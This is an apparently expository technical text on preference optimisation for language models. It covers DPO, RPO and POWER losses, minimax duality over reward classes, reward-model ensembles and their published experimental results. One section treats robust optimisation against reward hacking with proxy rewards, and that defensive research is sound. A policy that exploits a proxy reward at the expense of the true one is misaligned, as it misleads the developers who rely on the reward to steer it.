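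The DPO loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose the log-probability of the preferred response falls from −100 to −120 and that of the rejected response falls from −100 to −140. The gap has grown by 20, so the DPO loss falls, but the lost probability has gone to responses outside the comparison. The imitation term adds 20ηβ to the loss for the same change. In both model families that Liu and colleagues trained, the preferred responses kept a notably higher log-probability under RPO than under DPO.

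*Reg-DPO* (2025) finds the same asymmetry in training a 14-billion-parameter image-to-video model. Its gradient has coefficients of 2(DGR + r) on the preferred video and 2DGR on the rejected one, where r is the weight of the imitation term and DGR corresponds to w. Training was unstable without the imitation term. Raising r made the curves smoother, and once r reached roughly DGR, performance gradually improved instead of declining. The default is r = DGR, which gives the preferred video twice the coefficient of the rejected one.

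### One comparison, three responses

A small example from Liu and colleagues shows what DPO's loss does not determine. The example has one prompt and three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The dataset has one comparison, in which a beat b.

The DPO loss is

log( 1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β ).

It reaches its lowest value, zero, whenever π(b) = 0 and π(a) is positive, so c can have any probability below 1. One solution gives a and c probability 0.5 each, for an average true reward of 0.5, compared with 0.675 for the untrained reference policy. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) uses the same set-up and lists a solution with probability 0.2 on the preferred response and 0.8 on the response that nobody compared.

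When a is the baseline, RPO adds −ηβ · log π(a) to the loss. Both terms are lowest at π(a) = 1, so for any positive η, RPO's policy always answers a.

The loss in the example permits bad solutions, but gradient descent may not reach them. Suppose the model stores a separate score for each response and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. A DPO step raises a's score, lowers b's and leaves c's unchanged. Once a's score has risen by 1 and b's has fallen by 1, the probability of c has dropped from 0.1 to 0.067, and it approaches zero with further training. Rashidinejad and Tian raise this kind of objection to an earlier theoretical argument against DPO, which relied on changes to parameters for which there were no data.

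A language model uses the same parameters for all responses, so a step that makes b less likely may make c more likely. The imitation term counteracts this. A gradient step on this term raises the softmax score of a in proportion to 1 − π(a) and lowers the score of every other response, including c, in proportion to that response's probability.

RPO always answers a here because of a single label. If the true rewards of a and b are 1 and 0.5, an annotator prefers b 38% of the time. In that case RPO would always answer b and get a reward of 0.5, less than the reference policy gets. Averaged over the two possible labels, RPO gets 0.81 in this example, more than the reference policy.

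The final probability of c depends on the baseline. Liu and colleagues also allow the initial model's responses as the baseline. The imitation loss then equals KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) plus a constant, and c keeps exactly its reference probability of 0.1, because the preference loss depends only on the ratio of b to a. If the reference policy is instead uniform and η = β = 1, the solution is 0.533 for a, 0.133 for b and 0.333 for c. Using preferred responses as the baseline therefore moves probability away from everything the dataset does not contain, while using the reference policy leaves the probability of those responses roughly unchanged.

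### The missing bound on rewards

Now restrict all rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Let the reference policy be uniform, a the baseline and β = 1. The minimax problem is to choose r to minimise

η · log( (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)) + e^(r(c) − r(a))) / 3 ) + log( 1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)) ).

Both terms fall as a's reward rises relative to the others, so the solution is r = (1, 0, 0) for any positive η. The best policy for this reward assigns probability e/(e + 2), or 0.576, to a and 0.212 to each of b and c. The class of all rewards between 0 and 1 is convex and compact, so this is also the maximin policy.

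The RPO loss gives a probability of 1 on the same data because it places no bound on the rewards. π(b) and π(c) can reach zero only if the implied rewards of b and c fall infinitely far below that of a. Liu and colleagues' theorem assumes a compact reward class, and their performance bound assumes rewards between 0 and R_max, but their practical loss enforces neither.

As in the earlier example where A won the only comparison with B, the maximin and minimax values are still equal without the bound, and the maximin policy always answers a. But no minimax reward exists for training to converge to, so the result depends on when the developer stops training. Liu and colleagues trained one model family for one epoch and the other for two.

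The effect of the bound depends on R_max/β. With β = 1, the probability of a rises from 0.576 at R_max = 1 to 0.909 at R_max = 3 and 0.987 at R_max = 5. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, it is above 0.9999. At the small values of β that are common with DPO, a bound would hardly change the answer in this example.

A developer can use the formula for r to check whether a trained model respects a bound. The implied rewards can be shifted by a constant for each prompt to fit between 0 and R_max only if log(π_θ/π_ref) varies by at most R_max/β across responses to the same prompt. In the bounded solution above, the ratio is 1.73 for a and 0.64 for b and c, and the logarithms differ by exactly 1. A sample of responses can reveal a violation but cannot rule one out. Clipping the reward differences inside the preference loss would not enforce the bound, because the imitation term would keep raising the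 probability of a.

### POWER: weighted entropy in place of KL

Rashidinejad and Tian's method, POWER, starts from the same game but replaces the KL penalty with the weighted-entropy bonus described earlier:

max_π min_r η · ( E_π[r] − E_base[r] + β · H_w(π) ) + L_D(r).

Here H_w(π) is the average over prompts of −Σ_a w(a) · π(a|x) · log π(a|x). The weight w(a) is unrelated to the w in the gradient above.

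To find the best policy for a given reward, maximise Σ_a π(a|x) · [ r(x, a) − β · w(a) · log π(a|x) ] subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Since the derivative of π log π is log π + 1, the solution satisfies

r(x, a) = β · w(a) · ( log π_r(a|x) + 1 ) + λ(x),

where λ(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt and cancels in comparisons. The extra w(a) does not cancel unless both responses have the same weight.

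Let n⁺ and n⁻ be the numbers of tokens in the preferred and rejected responses. With the recommended inverse-length weights and the preferred responses as the baseline, the loss for one comparison is

−log σ( β · [ log π_θ(a⁺|x)/n⁺ − log π_θ(a⁻|x)/n⁻ + 1/n⁺ − 1/n⁻ ] ) − ηβ · log π_θ(a⁺|x)/n⁺.

Training with this loss does not require the reference policy's probabilities, so the initial model is now only the starting point, and nothing in the loss keeps the policy close to it. The loss also averages log-probabilities over tokens, so in POWER a preferred response of 400 tokens contributes about as much imitation loss as one of 100 tokens, whereas in RPO it contributes about four times as much. Averaging makes the reward differences much smaller, so POWER needs a larger β. Rashidinejad and Tian tried values from 1 to 20, compared with 0.001 to 0.1 for DPO. The length terms have little effect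 on long responses. For lengths of 100 and 200 tokens and β = 10, they shift the reward difference by 0.05.

SimPO (Meng et al., 2024) compares the same per-token averages, but it has no imitation term, and the developer sets its margin by hand.

The derivation of POWER contains a gap. Substituting the best policy back into the objective gives an exact minimax loss with one more term than POWER's, ηβ · E_π[w(a)], which is ηβ times the trained policy's average weight. Rashidinejad and Tian drop a term containing this average because they say it doesn't depend on the reward. But the average is taken over the best policy for that reward, so it depends on the reward unless all weights are equal.

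The omission favours short responses. Suppose the baseline gives a 100-token response and a 200-token response equally often. POWER's imitation term on its own is lowest when the policy gives the shorter response two thirds of the time. With the missing term restored, it is lowest when the policy matches the baseline's even split. If each prompt has only one baseline response, both versions favour that response. But in general, the policy that minimises POWER's published loss need not be the maximin policy for its objective, even when the reward class satisfies every condition.

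### Early experiments

Liu and colleagues compared RPO with DPO on two model families of about 7 billion parameters, one built on Mistral 7B and the other on Gemma 7B. They trained the Mistral family on preference comparisons from UltraFeedback, with about 60,000 prompts, and the Gemma family on a mixture of about 7,000 examples. They changed only the imitation term between the two methods.

For each family, they generated responses to 200 held-out prompts, had GPT-4 judge them and kept 150 usable judgements. RPO beat DPO 56% of the time in the first family and 54% in the second. With 150 judgements the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so neither result is clearly different from an even split. Pooling them gives 55% with a standard error of about 2.9 points, still less than two standard errors above 50%.

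AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 questions, and a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one of its own. In the first family, RPO won 21.0% of these comparisons and DPO won 17.3%, a gap of just under two standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent. After adjusting for the judge's preference for long answers, the scores were 23.3% and 21.2%. In the second family, the gap was less than 0.2 points on both measures. The training recipe mattered more than the imitation term. The officially released DPO model of the first family scored 13.2% after adjustment, 8 points below Liu and colleagues' own DPO run.

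The clearest gain was on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. A variant of RPO that averages the imitation loss over tokens solved 49.9%, compared with 45.3% for DPO and 45.4% for the reference model. The test set has 1,319 problems, so the gap between RPO and DPO is about 2.4 standard errors. This calculation accounts for the choice of problems but not for variation between training runs, and another DPO model from the same family solved 47.3%.

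Rashidinejad and Tian later compared POWER with many other methods, including DPO with an imitation term, using Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. They trained on HelpSteer2, which has about 7,000 comparisons, and UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000. The "base" settings used existing responses, while the "instruct" settings used responses sampled from the initial model. The table gives length-adjusted win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.0. POWER-DL is a version of POWER that changes the labels during training to reduce the influence of comparisons with little support.

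| Setting | DPO | DPO + imitation | SimPO | POWER | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, base | 18.5 | 18.3 | 25.4 | 29.6 | 31.5 |
| HelpSteer2, instruct | 40.9 | 39.9 | 43.2 | 43.5 | 47.2 |
| UltraFeedback, base | 22.5 | 19.1 | 24.4 | 23.7 | 27.0 |
| UltraFeedback, instruct | 44.2 | 46.0 | 43.2 | 46.9 | 49.0 |

Adding imitation to DPO lowered the score in three settings and raised it in the fourth. The pattern was the same on Arena-Hard, another benchmark with a GPT-4 judge. Several of these gaps are within sampling error, but there is no sign of a consistent benefit.

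The comparison may not be entirely fair to RPO. The smallest imitation weight that Rashidinejad and Tian tried was 0.0005. In RPO this weight is ηβ, so η = 0.005 gives 0.0005 only at β = 0.1, the largest β in their search. At every smaller β, η = 0.005 gives a weight below any they tested. They also selected models by how well the models ranked validation responses, which does not directly measure the quality of what a model writes.

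The imitation term did better on mathematics. In the HelpSteer2 base setting, the initial model solved 37.1% of GSM8K. DPO alone lowered this to 32.5%, while DPO with imitation raised it to 42.1%, above POWER's 35.3%. In the HelpSteer2 instruct setting, where the initial model was already strong, DPO with imitation scored 74.7%, below the 76.4% for DPO alone.

POWER scored up to 11 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval, but the two methods differ in several ways besides the imitation term. SimPO is a closer comparison because, like POWER, it averages over tokens and uses no reference policy. POWER scored about 4 points higher than SimPO in two settings and within a point of it in the other two. Averaging over tokens therefore probably accounts for part of POWER's lead over DPO.

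These experiments all test training losses without solving the maximin problem for comparison, so they provide no evidence on whether the maximin and minimax policies agree for a language model.

### Imitation terms in later training recipes

Recipes from 2025 and 2026 still include the imitation term, usually to keep training stable. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds it to DPO for models that work with images, to prevent the policy from collapsing. It writes the term in a different form from RPO's, as −α · log σ(log π_θ(a⁺|x)). Its gradient is the ordinary imitation gradient multiplied by 1/(1 + p), where p is the probability of the response. The two gradients are practically the same for all but very short responses, because p is then very close to zero.

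*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) uses DPO with an added imitation term as a baseline for another method. It tests imitation weights λ of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.03 gives the best result on AlpacaEval 2.0. The search stops at 0.5 because the two losses are about equal at that weight when training starts, and the paper treats imitation as a regulariser that should not dominate.

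Weights like these are hard to carry over from one recipe to another. DPO's loss starts at log 2, or 0.69, so if the weighted imitation term matches it at λ = 0.5, the imitation loss is about 1.4. That is plausible as an average per token, but the sum over a whole response is often in the hundreds. For a response of 200 tokens, a weight of 0.03 on the average equals a weight of 0.00015 on the sum. The rubric-reward recipe, by contrast, deliberately leaves out length normalisation. A developer who copies a weight without checking whether the loss is averaged or summed could make the imitation term hundreds of times too strong or too weak.

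Other recipes change the data that the model imitates. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) includes a baseline method that applies DPO to a small set of comparisons and imitation, with a weight of 1, to responses that nobody has compared. The RPO derivation formally allows this, since its baseline policy can be any fixed policy. But Liu and colleagues' guarantee requires the comparisons to cover the baseline policy, and unpaired responses may be very different from anything annotators judged. A more practical objection, raised in the 2025 paper, is that this loss treats every unpaired response as a good example. The paper's own method first separates the responses that would probably win a comparison from those that would probably lose.

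Some tasks may need little beyond imitation. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) trains code models to fill a gap in a program without using functions or other elements that do not exist. SFT on the preferred completions came within one percentage point of ORPO, which combines imitation with a preference term, on exact matches. DPO collapsed on the same pairs. The paper attributes this to the need to stop at the right place. DPO can lower its loss by moving towards any completion that differs from the rejected one, including one that runs past the end of the gap, while imitation trains the model on completions that stop where they should. The paper selected its training pairs for difficulty, and it credits this selection with putting most of the preference information into the preferred completions.

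## What to do when a condition fails

If a reward class fails only the compactness condition, the developer can usually fix this by bounding the rewards or the network's weights. If the class is not convex-like, such as a list of separately trained reward models, the developer can either give the opponent more options until a minimax theorem applies or solve the maximin problem without exchanging the order of play.

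### Letting the opponent randomise

With a finite list of reward models, the duality gap arises because an opponent who moves first must commit to one model, and the policy player can then specialise in it. Suppose the opponent may commit to a probability distribution ρ over rewards instead. The policy player knows ρ but not which reward the opponent will draw from it. The score of a policy is then its average score over the draw:

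Φ(π, ρ) = E_{r∼ρ}[ φ(π, r) ].

Letting the opponent randomise doesn't change the maximin value. An opponent who has seen the policy gains nothing by randomising, since an average of scores is never below the lowest of them. But an opponent who moves first can hedge by randomising, so the minimax value can fall.

It falls all the way to the maximin value if 𝓡 is compact and φ is continuous in the reward. Averaging two distributions gives another distribution, and Φ is linear in ρ, so Φ is convex-like on the opponent's side even when φ was not. The set of all distributions over a compact class is itself compact, under the usual notion of convergence for distributions. On the policy side, a mixture that scores at least the average of two policies under every reward also does so under every distribution. Fan's theorem therefore gives

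max_π min_r φ(π, r) = min_ρ max_π Φ(π, ρ).

For K reward models r₁, …, r_K, a distribution is a list of weights λ₁, …, λ_K that are not negative and add up to 1. Let r̄ = Σ λ_k r_k be the weighted average reward. The policy affects Φ only through r̄ and the KL penalty, so the best reply to the weights is π_r̄, the reference policy reweighted by exp(r̄/β). Substituting it leaves a function of the weights alone:

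F(λ) = η · ( β · E_x[log Z_r̄(x)] − E_base[r̄] ) + Σ λ_k · L_D(r_k).

F is convex because log Z_r̄ is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials whose exponents are linear in the weights. The developer therefore has to minimise a convex function of only K numbers, however large and non-convex the networks are. The resulting policy is optimal for the weighted average reward. It is also the maximin policy, because the KL penalty makes the best reply unique.

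The slope of F in the direction of λ_k is

η · ( E_π[r_k] − E_base[r_k] ) + L_D(r_k), with π = π_r̄.

This is the policy's score under model k, apart from a KL term that is the same for every model. At the solution, the policy therefore has the same score under every model with positive weight, and no lower score under any other model. A developer can check this by evaluating the policy K times, without searching for a worst reward.

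### An ensemble of two models

Take one prompt, two responses and the reward models (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). Leave out the data and the baseline, and set β = 0.2 with a uniform reference policy. If the first model has weight w, the average reward is (w, 0.5 − 0.5w), and

F(w) = 0.2 · log( ½ · e^(5w) + ½ · e^(2.5 − 2.5w) ).

At the minimum, the policy must have the same expected reward under both models. If the policy gives the first response with probability p, then p = 0.5 · (1 − p), so p = 1/3. The best reply to r̄ has odds p/(1 − p) = exp((1.5w − 0.5)/0.2), which must equal 1/2, so w = 0.241. The policy's expected reward is 1/3 under either model and the KL penalty is 0.011, so the maximin value and the minimax value over distributions are both 0.322.

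An opponent restricted to a single model would choose (0, 0.5), which gives a minimax value of 0.377. The best policy for that model almost always gives the second response and does badly if the first model is right. The table compares these solutions with two common ways of combining an ensemble.

| Reward used for training | Probability of first response | Reward under (1, 0) | Reward under (0, 0.5) | Guaranteed score |
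|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average with w = 0.241 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.322 |
| Lowest score for each response | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.111 | 0.079 |
| Single minimax model | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.462 | −0.009 |

Equal weights do poorly because the first model's larger rewards dominate the average. Taking the lowest score for each response gives the reward (0, 0), so the policy stays at the reference, which happens to be a reasonable hedge here.

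### Finding the weights for a language model

The same K weights apply to all prompts, which fits the assumption that one of the models is right on every prompt but the developer doesn't know which. If the opponent could choose new weights for each prompt, it could combine one model's errors on some prompts with another's errors on others, and the policy would be more cautious than the ensemble justifies.

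log Z_r̄ is hard to compute because it depends on every possible response. A developer could estimate it by averaging exp(r̄/β) over responses from the reference policy, but this works badly when β is small. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1, nearly all of the true average comes from responses about ten standard deviations above the mean, and no realistic sample contains one.

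The developer can instead alternate between the two players, training the policy for a while on the current average reward, then scoring its responses with all K models and shifting weight towards the models that give the lowest scores. The scores must include the loss term and subtract the baseline's average reward.

A family of neural networks contains infinitely many rewards, so the developer has to build up the list. After solving the problem for a few models, they can search the family for the reward that is worst for the current policy, add it to the list and solve again. They stop when the search finds no reward that scores the policy noticeably lower than the models already on the list do. This is the same search that estimates the duality gap of a trained pair, and here too it may miss the worst reward.

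### Distributions and the convex hull

A developer could instead enlarge the class to its convex hull, which for K models is the set of all weighted averages r̄. Without the data loss, this is equivalent to allowing distributions, because φ is then linear in the reward and a policy's score under the average reward equals the average of its scores under the models. The two remedies are also equivalent when the developer replaces the penalty with a confidence set, because the loss then limits which rewards the opponent may use but does not enter the score.

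With the loss in φ, the hull can give a lower value. Since the Bradley–Terry loss is convex,

L_D(r̄) ≤ Σ λ_k · L_D(r_k).

An opponent who randomises over models incurs the average of their losses, which is the right-hand side, while an opponent who chooses the average model r̄ from the hull incurs only the loss of r̄, which is the left-hand side. That loss can be small even when the models being averaged fit the data poorly, because their errors can cancel.

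In the earlier example with models (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), suppose that each response won half of many comparisons, η = 1, and the baseline is uniform. The models' losses are 0.813 and 0.724. The hull also contains (1/3, 1/3), whose loss is 0.693, the lowest any reward can reach on these data. The maximin policy over the hull gives each response half the time, for a value of 0.693. If we use distributions over the two models instead of the hull, the policy gives the first response 44% of the time, and the value is 0.752.

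If the developer believes that one of the K models is correct, distributions are better, because the hull adds rewards that the developer considers false and the policy must hedge against them too. If the models are noisy estimates and the true reward may lie between them, the hull describes the uncertainty better. Using the hull makes the computation no harder, because L_D(r̄) replaces the average loss in F and F remains convex in the weights.

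### Fictitious play and random bandits

Fictitious play, which George Brown published in 1951, finds such a distribution by playing the game repeatedly. In each round, the policy player chooses the best policy for the average of the rewards chosen so far, and the opponent chooses the worst reward for the average of the policies chosen so far. The share of rounds in which the opponent chose model k approximates λ_k.

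In the two-model example without a KL penalty, the average policy approaches the one that gives the first response a third of the time. But the best policy in any single round generally gives the same response every time, and its guarantee is 0. The developer therefore has to deploy the average policy rather than the one from the last round.

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) tested fictitious play on five-armed bandits, where each arm is an action with a noisy reward. The opponent chose from a set of modified versions of the original reward. Fictitious play failed when the policy player saw only the reward of the arm it had pulled. A version that saw noisy rewards for all five arms came close to the best method in the test. A developer with an ensemble is closer to this second situation, because they can run every reward model on any response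 they have sampled.

A later experiment in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) used a finite list of rewards, as an ensemble does. Eysenbach and Levine generated ten bandit problems, each with five arms and five reward functions. They drew the rewards from a standard normal distribution, then added constants to make them positive. They measured each policy's worst expected reward over the five functions and scaled it so that the best possible result was 1. They assumed that fictitious play, which this time had access to the full reward functions, reached that optimum.

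Their own method searches for a single substitute reward s whose maximum-entropy policy has a good guarantee. Such a policy maximises E_π[s] + H(π), where H(π) is the entropy, a measure of the policy's randomness, so it gives each response a probability proportional to exp(s). The method requires, for every reward r_k on the list,

Σ_a exp( s(a) − r_k(a) ) ≤ 1.

By Jensen's inequality, E_π[s] + H(π) − E_π[r_k] is at most the logarithm of this sum, which is at most zero. The entropy objective, E_π[s] + H(π), is therefore a lower bound on the policy's expected reward under every r_k. The method alternates between improving s, a convex problem, and updating the policy.

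It reached 0.91 on average. A uniformly random policy reached 0.60, and the best policy for the pointwise minimum, which gives each arm its lowest value on the list, reached 0.56. On the models (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), the substitute reward gives a guarantee of 0.308, or 92% of the best possible 0.333. For problems this small, though, a developer can find the exact answer by using linear programming to maximise v subject to E_π[r_k] ≥ v for every k.

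The pointwise minimum probably did so badly because it gives the policy no incentive to mix arms, though Eysenbach and Levine do not explain the result. With no KL penalty or entropy bonus, the best policy for a single reward always picks the same arm. For the pointwise minimum, this is the arm with the highest worst-case reward, which gives the best guarantee of any deterministic policy. But different rewards usually penalise different arms, so a mixture can guarantee a higher expected reward.

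The size of the effect follows from the distribution of the rewards. Before adding constants, the median guarantee is about −0.42 for the best single arm, about −0.50 for the uniform policy, and exactly 0 for the best mixture. The median for the best mixture is 0 because swapping the two players and reversing the sign of every reward gives a game with the same distribution. Choosing the best single arm is therefore hardly better than choosing at random. Ten problems are too few to tell from the difference between 0.56 and 0.60 which is better.

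### Solving the maximin problem directly

If a formula gives the worst reward for each policy, a developer does not need to exchange the order of play. The maximin problem then becomes an ordinary maximisation, and the reward class does not need to be convex.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) gives such a formula for a class of rewards built around a proxy, which is a reward the developer can compute but which only partly tracks the true one. The paper builds on a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which the proxy must correlate with the true reward on a reference policy's behaviour but can differ from it arbitrarily elsewhere.

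Their tasks take place over many steps, so they describe a policy by its occupancy μ_π, the discounted share of time that it spends on each pair of state and action. The policy's return is the average of r under μ_π. In a problem with one prompt and one response, the occupancy is simply π. They scale the proxy to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference occupancy μ_ref. The reward class then contains every r with

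E_ref[r] = 0, E_ref[r²] = 1 and E_ref[r · r_proxy] = c,

where c is the assumed correlation. They also allow other means and variances, but these only shift and scale every policy's worst-case return and do not affect which policy is best.

The class of rewards is not convex, as Liu, Sun and Zheng note, because the variance must equal 1 exactly. Suppose there are three responses, a uniform reference policy, the proxy (1.22, 0, −1.22) and c = 0.6. Only two rewards meet the conditions, (1.30, −1.13, −0.17) and (0.17, 1.13, −1.30). Their average has variance 0.36, so it is not in the class.

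Without a KL penalty, maximin and minimax differ here. An opponent who moves first would choose the second reward, which gives a minimax value of 1.13. The best policy for that reward always gives the second response, which earns −1.13 under the first reward. The maximin policy gives the first response two thirds of the time and the second response one third of the time, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.49.

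To find the worst reward for a given policy, compare its occupancy with the reference. Let ℓ = μ_π/μ_ref, and let m = E_π[r_proxy] be the policy's average proxy reward. We can split the change in occupancy into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder e that is uncorrelated with it:

ℓ − 1 = m · r_proxy + e.

The variance of ℓ − 1 under the reference policy is the χ² divergence of μ_π from μ_ref, so the variance of e is χ² − m². Every reward in the class is c · r_proxy plus a term that is uncorrelated with the proxy and has variance 1 − c². The opponent lowers the return most by making this term point exactly against e:

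r* = c · r_proxy − √(1 − c²) · e / √(χ² − m²).

The policy's guaranteed return is therefore

c · m − √(1 − c²) · √(χ² − m²).

Liu, Sun and Zheng reach the same result with Lagrange multipliers. In the example, the policy that always gives the response with the highest proxy reward has m = 1.22 and χ² = 2, so its guarantee is 0.73 − 0.57, or about 0.17. For the maximin policy, χ² and m² are both 2/3, so the second term is zero and the guarantee is 0.6 · 0.82 = 0.49.

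The formula penalises moving away from the reference policy only when the move doesn't follow the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation, penalises all of √χ². (This ORPO is unrelated to the preference-optimisation method with the same abbreviation.) The new penalty is also larger relative to the proxy reward. For a scaled proxy with c = 0.4, its weight is √(1 − c²)/c = 2.29, compared with 0.92 in the earlier method.

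The three conditions do not constrain the reward of a state–action pair that the reference policy never reaches. The opponent can make that reward arbitrarily low, so any policy that visits the pair has no guaranteed minimum return.

A developer could also make this class convex by allowing any variance up to 1. Each policy's worst case would stay the same, but in the example an opponent moving first could choose (0.49, 0.49, −0.98), which would lower the minimax value to 0.49. The closed formula makes this step unnecessary.

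### Linear rewards and experiments with proxies

The full class contains many implausible rewards, so Liu, Sun and Zheng also restrict it to weighted sums of known features, such as speed and acceleration in a traffic task. The weights θ must be non-negative and satisfy the same three conditions. This class is generally not convex either, because fixing the variance confines the weights to the surface of an ellipsoid.

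Liu, Sun and Zheng derive a formula for the worst-case weights by transforming the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal size under the reference policy. Each worst-case weight is then zero or a multiple of how far the policy moves against the corresponding feature. The formula requires the weights on the transformed features to be non-negative. When the original features are correlated, this differs from requiring non-negative weights on the originals, so the developer should check the recovered weights before interpreting them.

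Both versions of the algorithm estimate ℓ by training a network to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the reference policy's, then improve the policy with PPO. Liu, Sun and Zheng prove that, apart from a term for the network's limitations, the error in ℓ shrinks like n^(−1/4) with n samples, so halving this part of the error takes about 16 times as much data.

The experiments tested the methods on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose management, a tomato-watering grid world and RLHF, with five random seeds each. The correlation chosen for training was 0.3 for traffic control, 0.7 for pandemic policy, 0.9 for blood-glucose management, and 0.4 for both the tomato-watering grid world and RLHF. In the RLHF task, a language model with 70 million parameters supplied the proxy reward and one with 8 billion supplied the true reward.

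In the main comparison, which covers every task except tomato watering, the general method had the highest worst-case return. The linear method was best when the opponent could use only rewards that were linear in the proxy's features. When the opponent could also use features of the true reward that were absent in training, the linear method did worse, while the general method lost little. In the RLHF task, an ensemble of reward models had a lower worst-case return than the general method, and its true reward was only slightly higher than the reference policy's.

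These comparisons somewhat favour the new methods, because the general method trains on the worst-case formula that the evaluation uses. A separate test on the traffic and pandemic tasks is more informative. At each of several correlations, Liu, Sun and Zheng drew 1,000 sets of weights for the true reward's features and measured the average and variance of the return, without retraining the policies. The general method had the highest average and lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. The linear method did best near 0.3 in the traffic task and between 0.7 and 0.9 in the pandemic task.

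Part of the improvement came from estimating ℓ more accurately. When Liu, Sun and Zheng trained the earlier method's network for longer, without changing its objective, its worst-case performance improved and it spent much less time on pairs that the reference policy never visits.

A developer still has to choose c. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return, a method that doesn't use the true reward. But if a policy has a positive m, its guarantee rises with c even if the policy stays the same. So a high guarantee at some value of c is not evidence that the proxy is that well correlated with the true reward.

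### Policies that are not concave in their parameters

The policy-side check has so far relied on mixing complete policies. In a task with several steps, averaging the probabilities of individual actions instead can give a much worse result. Suppose a response has two tokens, and AA and BB each earn 1 while AB and BA earn 0. A policy that always writes A earns 1, as does one that always writes B. Averaging their token probabilities gives a policy that picks A or B with equal probability at each step, which earns only 0.5 on average. So the return is not concave in the token probabilities, and it is even less likely to be concave in a network's weights.

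Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023), in *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, prove a minimax theorem that does not need concavity. A superlevel set contains all the policies that score at or above a given level. It is connected if we can move continuously between any two of its members without leaving it. The theorem requires a stronger property called equiconnectedness. Any two policies must be joined by a path on which no policy scores less than the worse of the two, and the same path must work for every reward.

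They construct this path by weighting each policy's action probabilities by how often that policy visits the state:

π_α(a|s) = [ α · μ₁(s) · π₁(a|s) + (1 − α) · μ₂(s) · π₂(a|s) ] / [ α · μ₁(s) + (1 − α) · μ₂(s) ].

Here μ₁(s) and μ₂(s) are the long-run shares of time the two policies spend in state s. In the token example, the state after the first token is the text so far. If that text is A, only the first policy could have written it, so π_α follows the first policy and writes A again. π_α therefore always produces AA or BB and earns 1.

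For tabular policies, which store a separate probability for every action in every state, Zeng and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions. They also assume every policy produces an ergodic process, one that keeps returning to every state and does not cycle with a fixed period. Their objective is the long-run average reward, with no KL penalty.

The occupancy of π_α is the weighted average of the two policies' occupancies. Under every reward, its return is therefore the same weighted average of their returns, so the tabular case already meets Fan's concave-like condition.

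The proof for neural policies adds assumptions about the network. Every state must have a distinct feature vector. The activation function must be strictly monotonic, take every real value and not equal a weighted sum of shifted copies of itself. Leaky ReLU meets these conditions. The first layer must have at least twice as many units as there are states, and each later layer must be narrower than the one before. Under these assumptions, the returns are also equiconnected in the network's parameters, and the maximin and minimax values agree.

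The width assumption rules out language models, because every possible text is a separate state. With the vocabulary and length limit used earlier, the first layer would need more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ units. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that such networks are impractical when there are many states. A network this wide can also represent any policy that gives every action a positive probability, so the neural result covers essentially the same policies as the tabular one.

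Equiconnectedness is no easier to satisfy than mixing if the opponent can choose any reward function. If a policy on the path had an occupancy that was not a weighted average of the endpoints' occupancies, a hyperplane would separate it from all such averages, and the policy would have a lower return than both endpoints under the corresponding reward. The path must therefore contain every mixture of the two policies. With a restricted reward class, the condition has to hold only for rewards in that class, so a policy family that lacks some mixtures could still satisfy it, but nobody appears to have shown this for a transformer.

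Zeng and colleagues' theorem requires the rewards to form a convex, compact set and the score to be convex in the reward. Replacing a tabular policy with a network therefore doesn't fix a non-convex ensemble of rewards. A developer can instead apply the theorem to distributions over the ensemble, which form a convex, compact set.

When a family of trained models lacks the necessary mixtures, the developer can create them by choosing one of several models at random to write each whole response. With K reward models, some mixture of at most K policies achieves the best guarantee if we count the KL penalty as the average of the individual policies' penalties. This requires training, storing and serving several models.

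## What the guarantee says about reward-model error

A policy's worst-case score limits how far an error in the reward model can mislead a developer, provided that the true reward r* belongs to the reward class. Liu and colleagues use this to bound how far the maximin policy can fall short of another policy in true reward. The bound depends on how well the comparisons cover that other policy and on how large the reward class is.

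### A lower bound on the true reward

Let G(π) be the worst-case score of a policy π, the minimum of φ(π, r) over the class. If r* is in the class, the opponent could have chosen it, so G(π) is at most φ(π, r*). Writing out φ and rearranging gives

E_π[r*] − E_base[r*] ≥ ( G(π) − L_D(r*) ) / η + β · E_x[KL(π ‖ π_ref)].

In the earlier example where C beat A in their only comparison, the maximin policy answers A about 95% of the time. If the thousand comparisons of A with B split exactly as the true rewards predict, G(π) is 0.00062 below L_D(r*). Dividing this gap by η = 0.01 shows that the policy earns at most 0.062 less than always answering A. The actual difference is 0.05.

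The developer does not know L_D(r*), the loss of the true reward. By a lemma in Liu and colleagues' proof, with probability at least 1 − δ, L_D(r*) exceeds the lowest loss in the class by at most 3Λ/N, where Λ = log(𝒩/δ). The covering number 𝒩 is the smallest number of rewards needed for every reward in the class to be within a small distance ε of one of them at every input. With Λ = 9, N = 60,000 and η = 0.005, using the lowest loss in place of L_D(r*) weakens the lower bound by at most 0.09 units of reward.

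This bound holds for all policies at once, including one chosen after looking at the data, and doesn't require convexity. But it only compares a policy with the baseline, and doesn't limit how much better some other policy might be.

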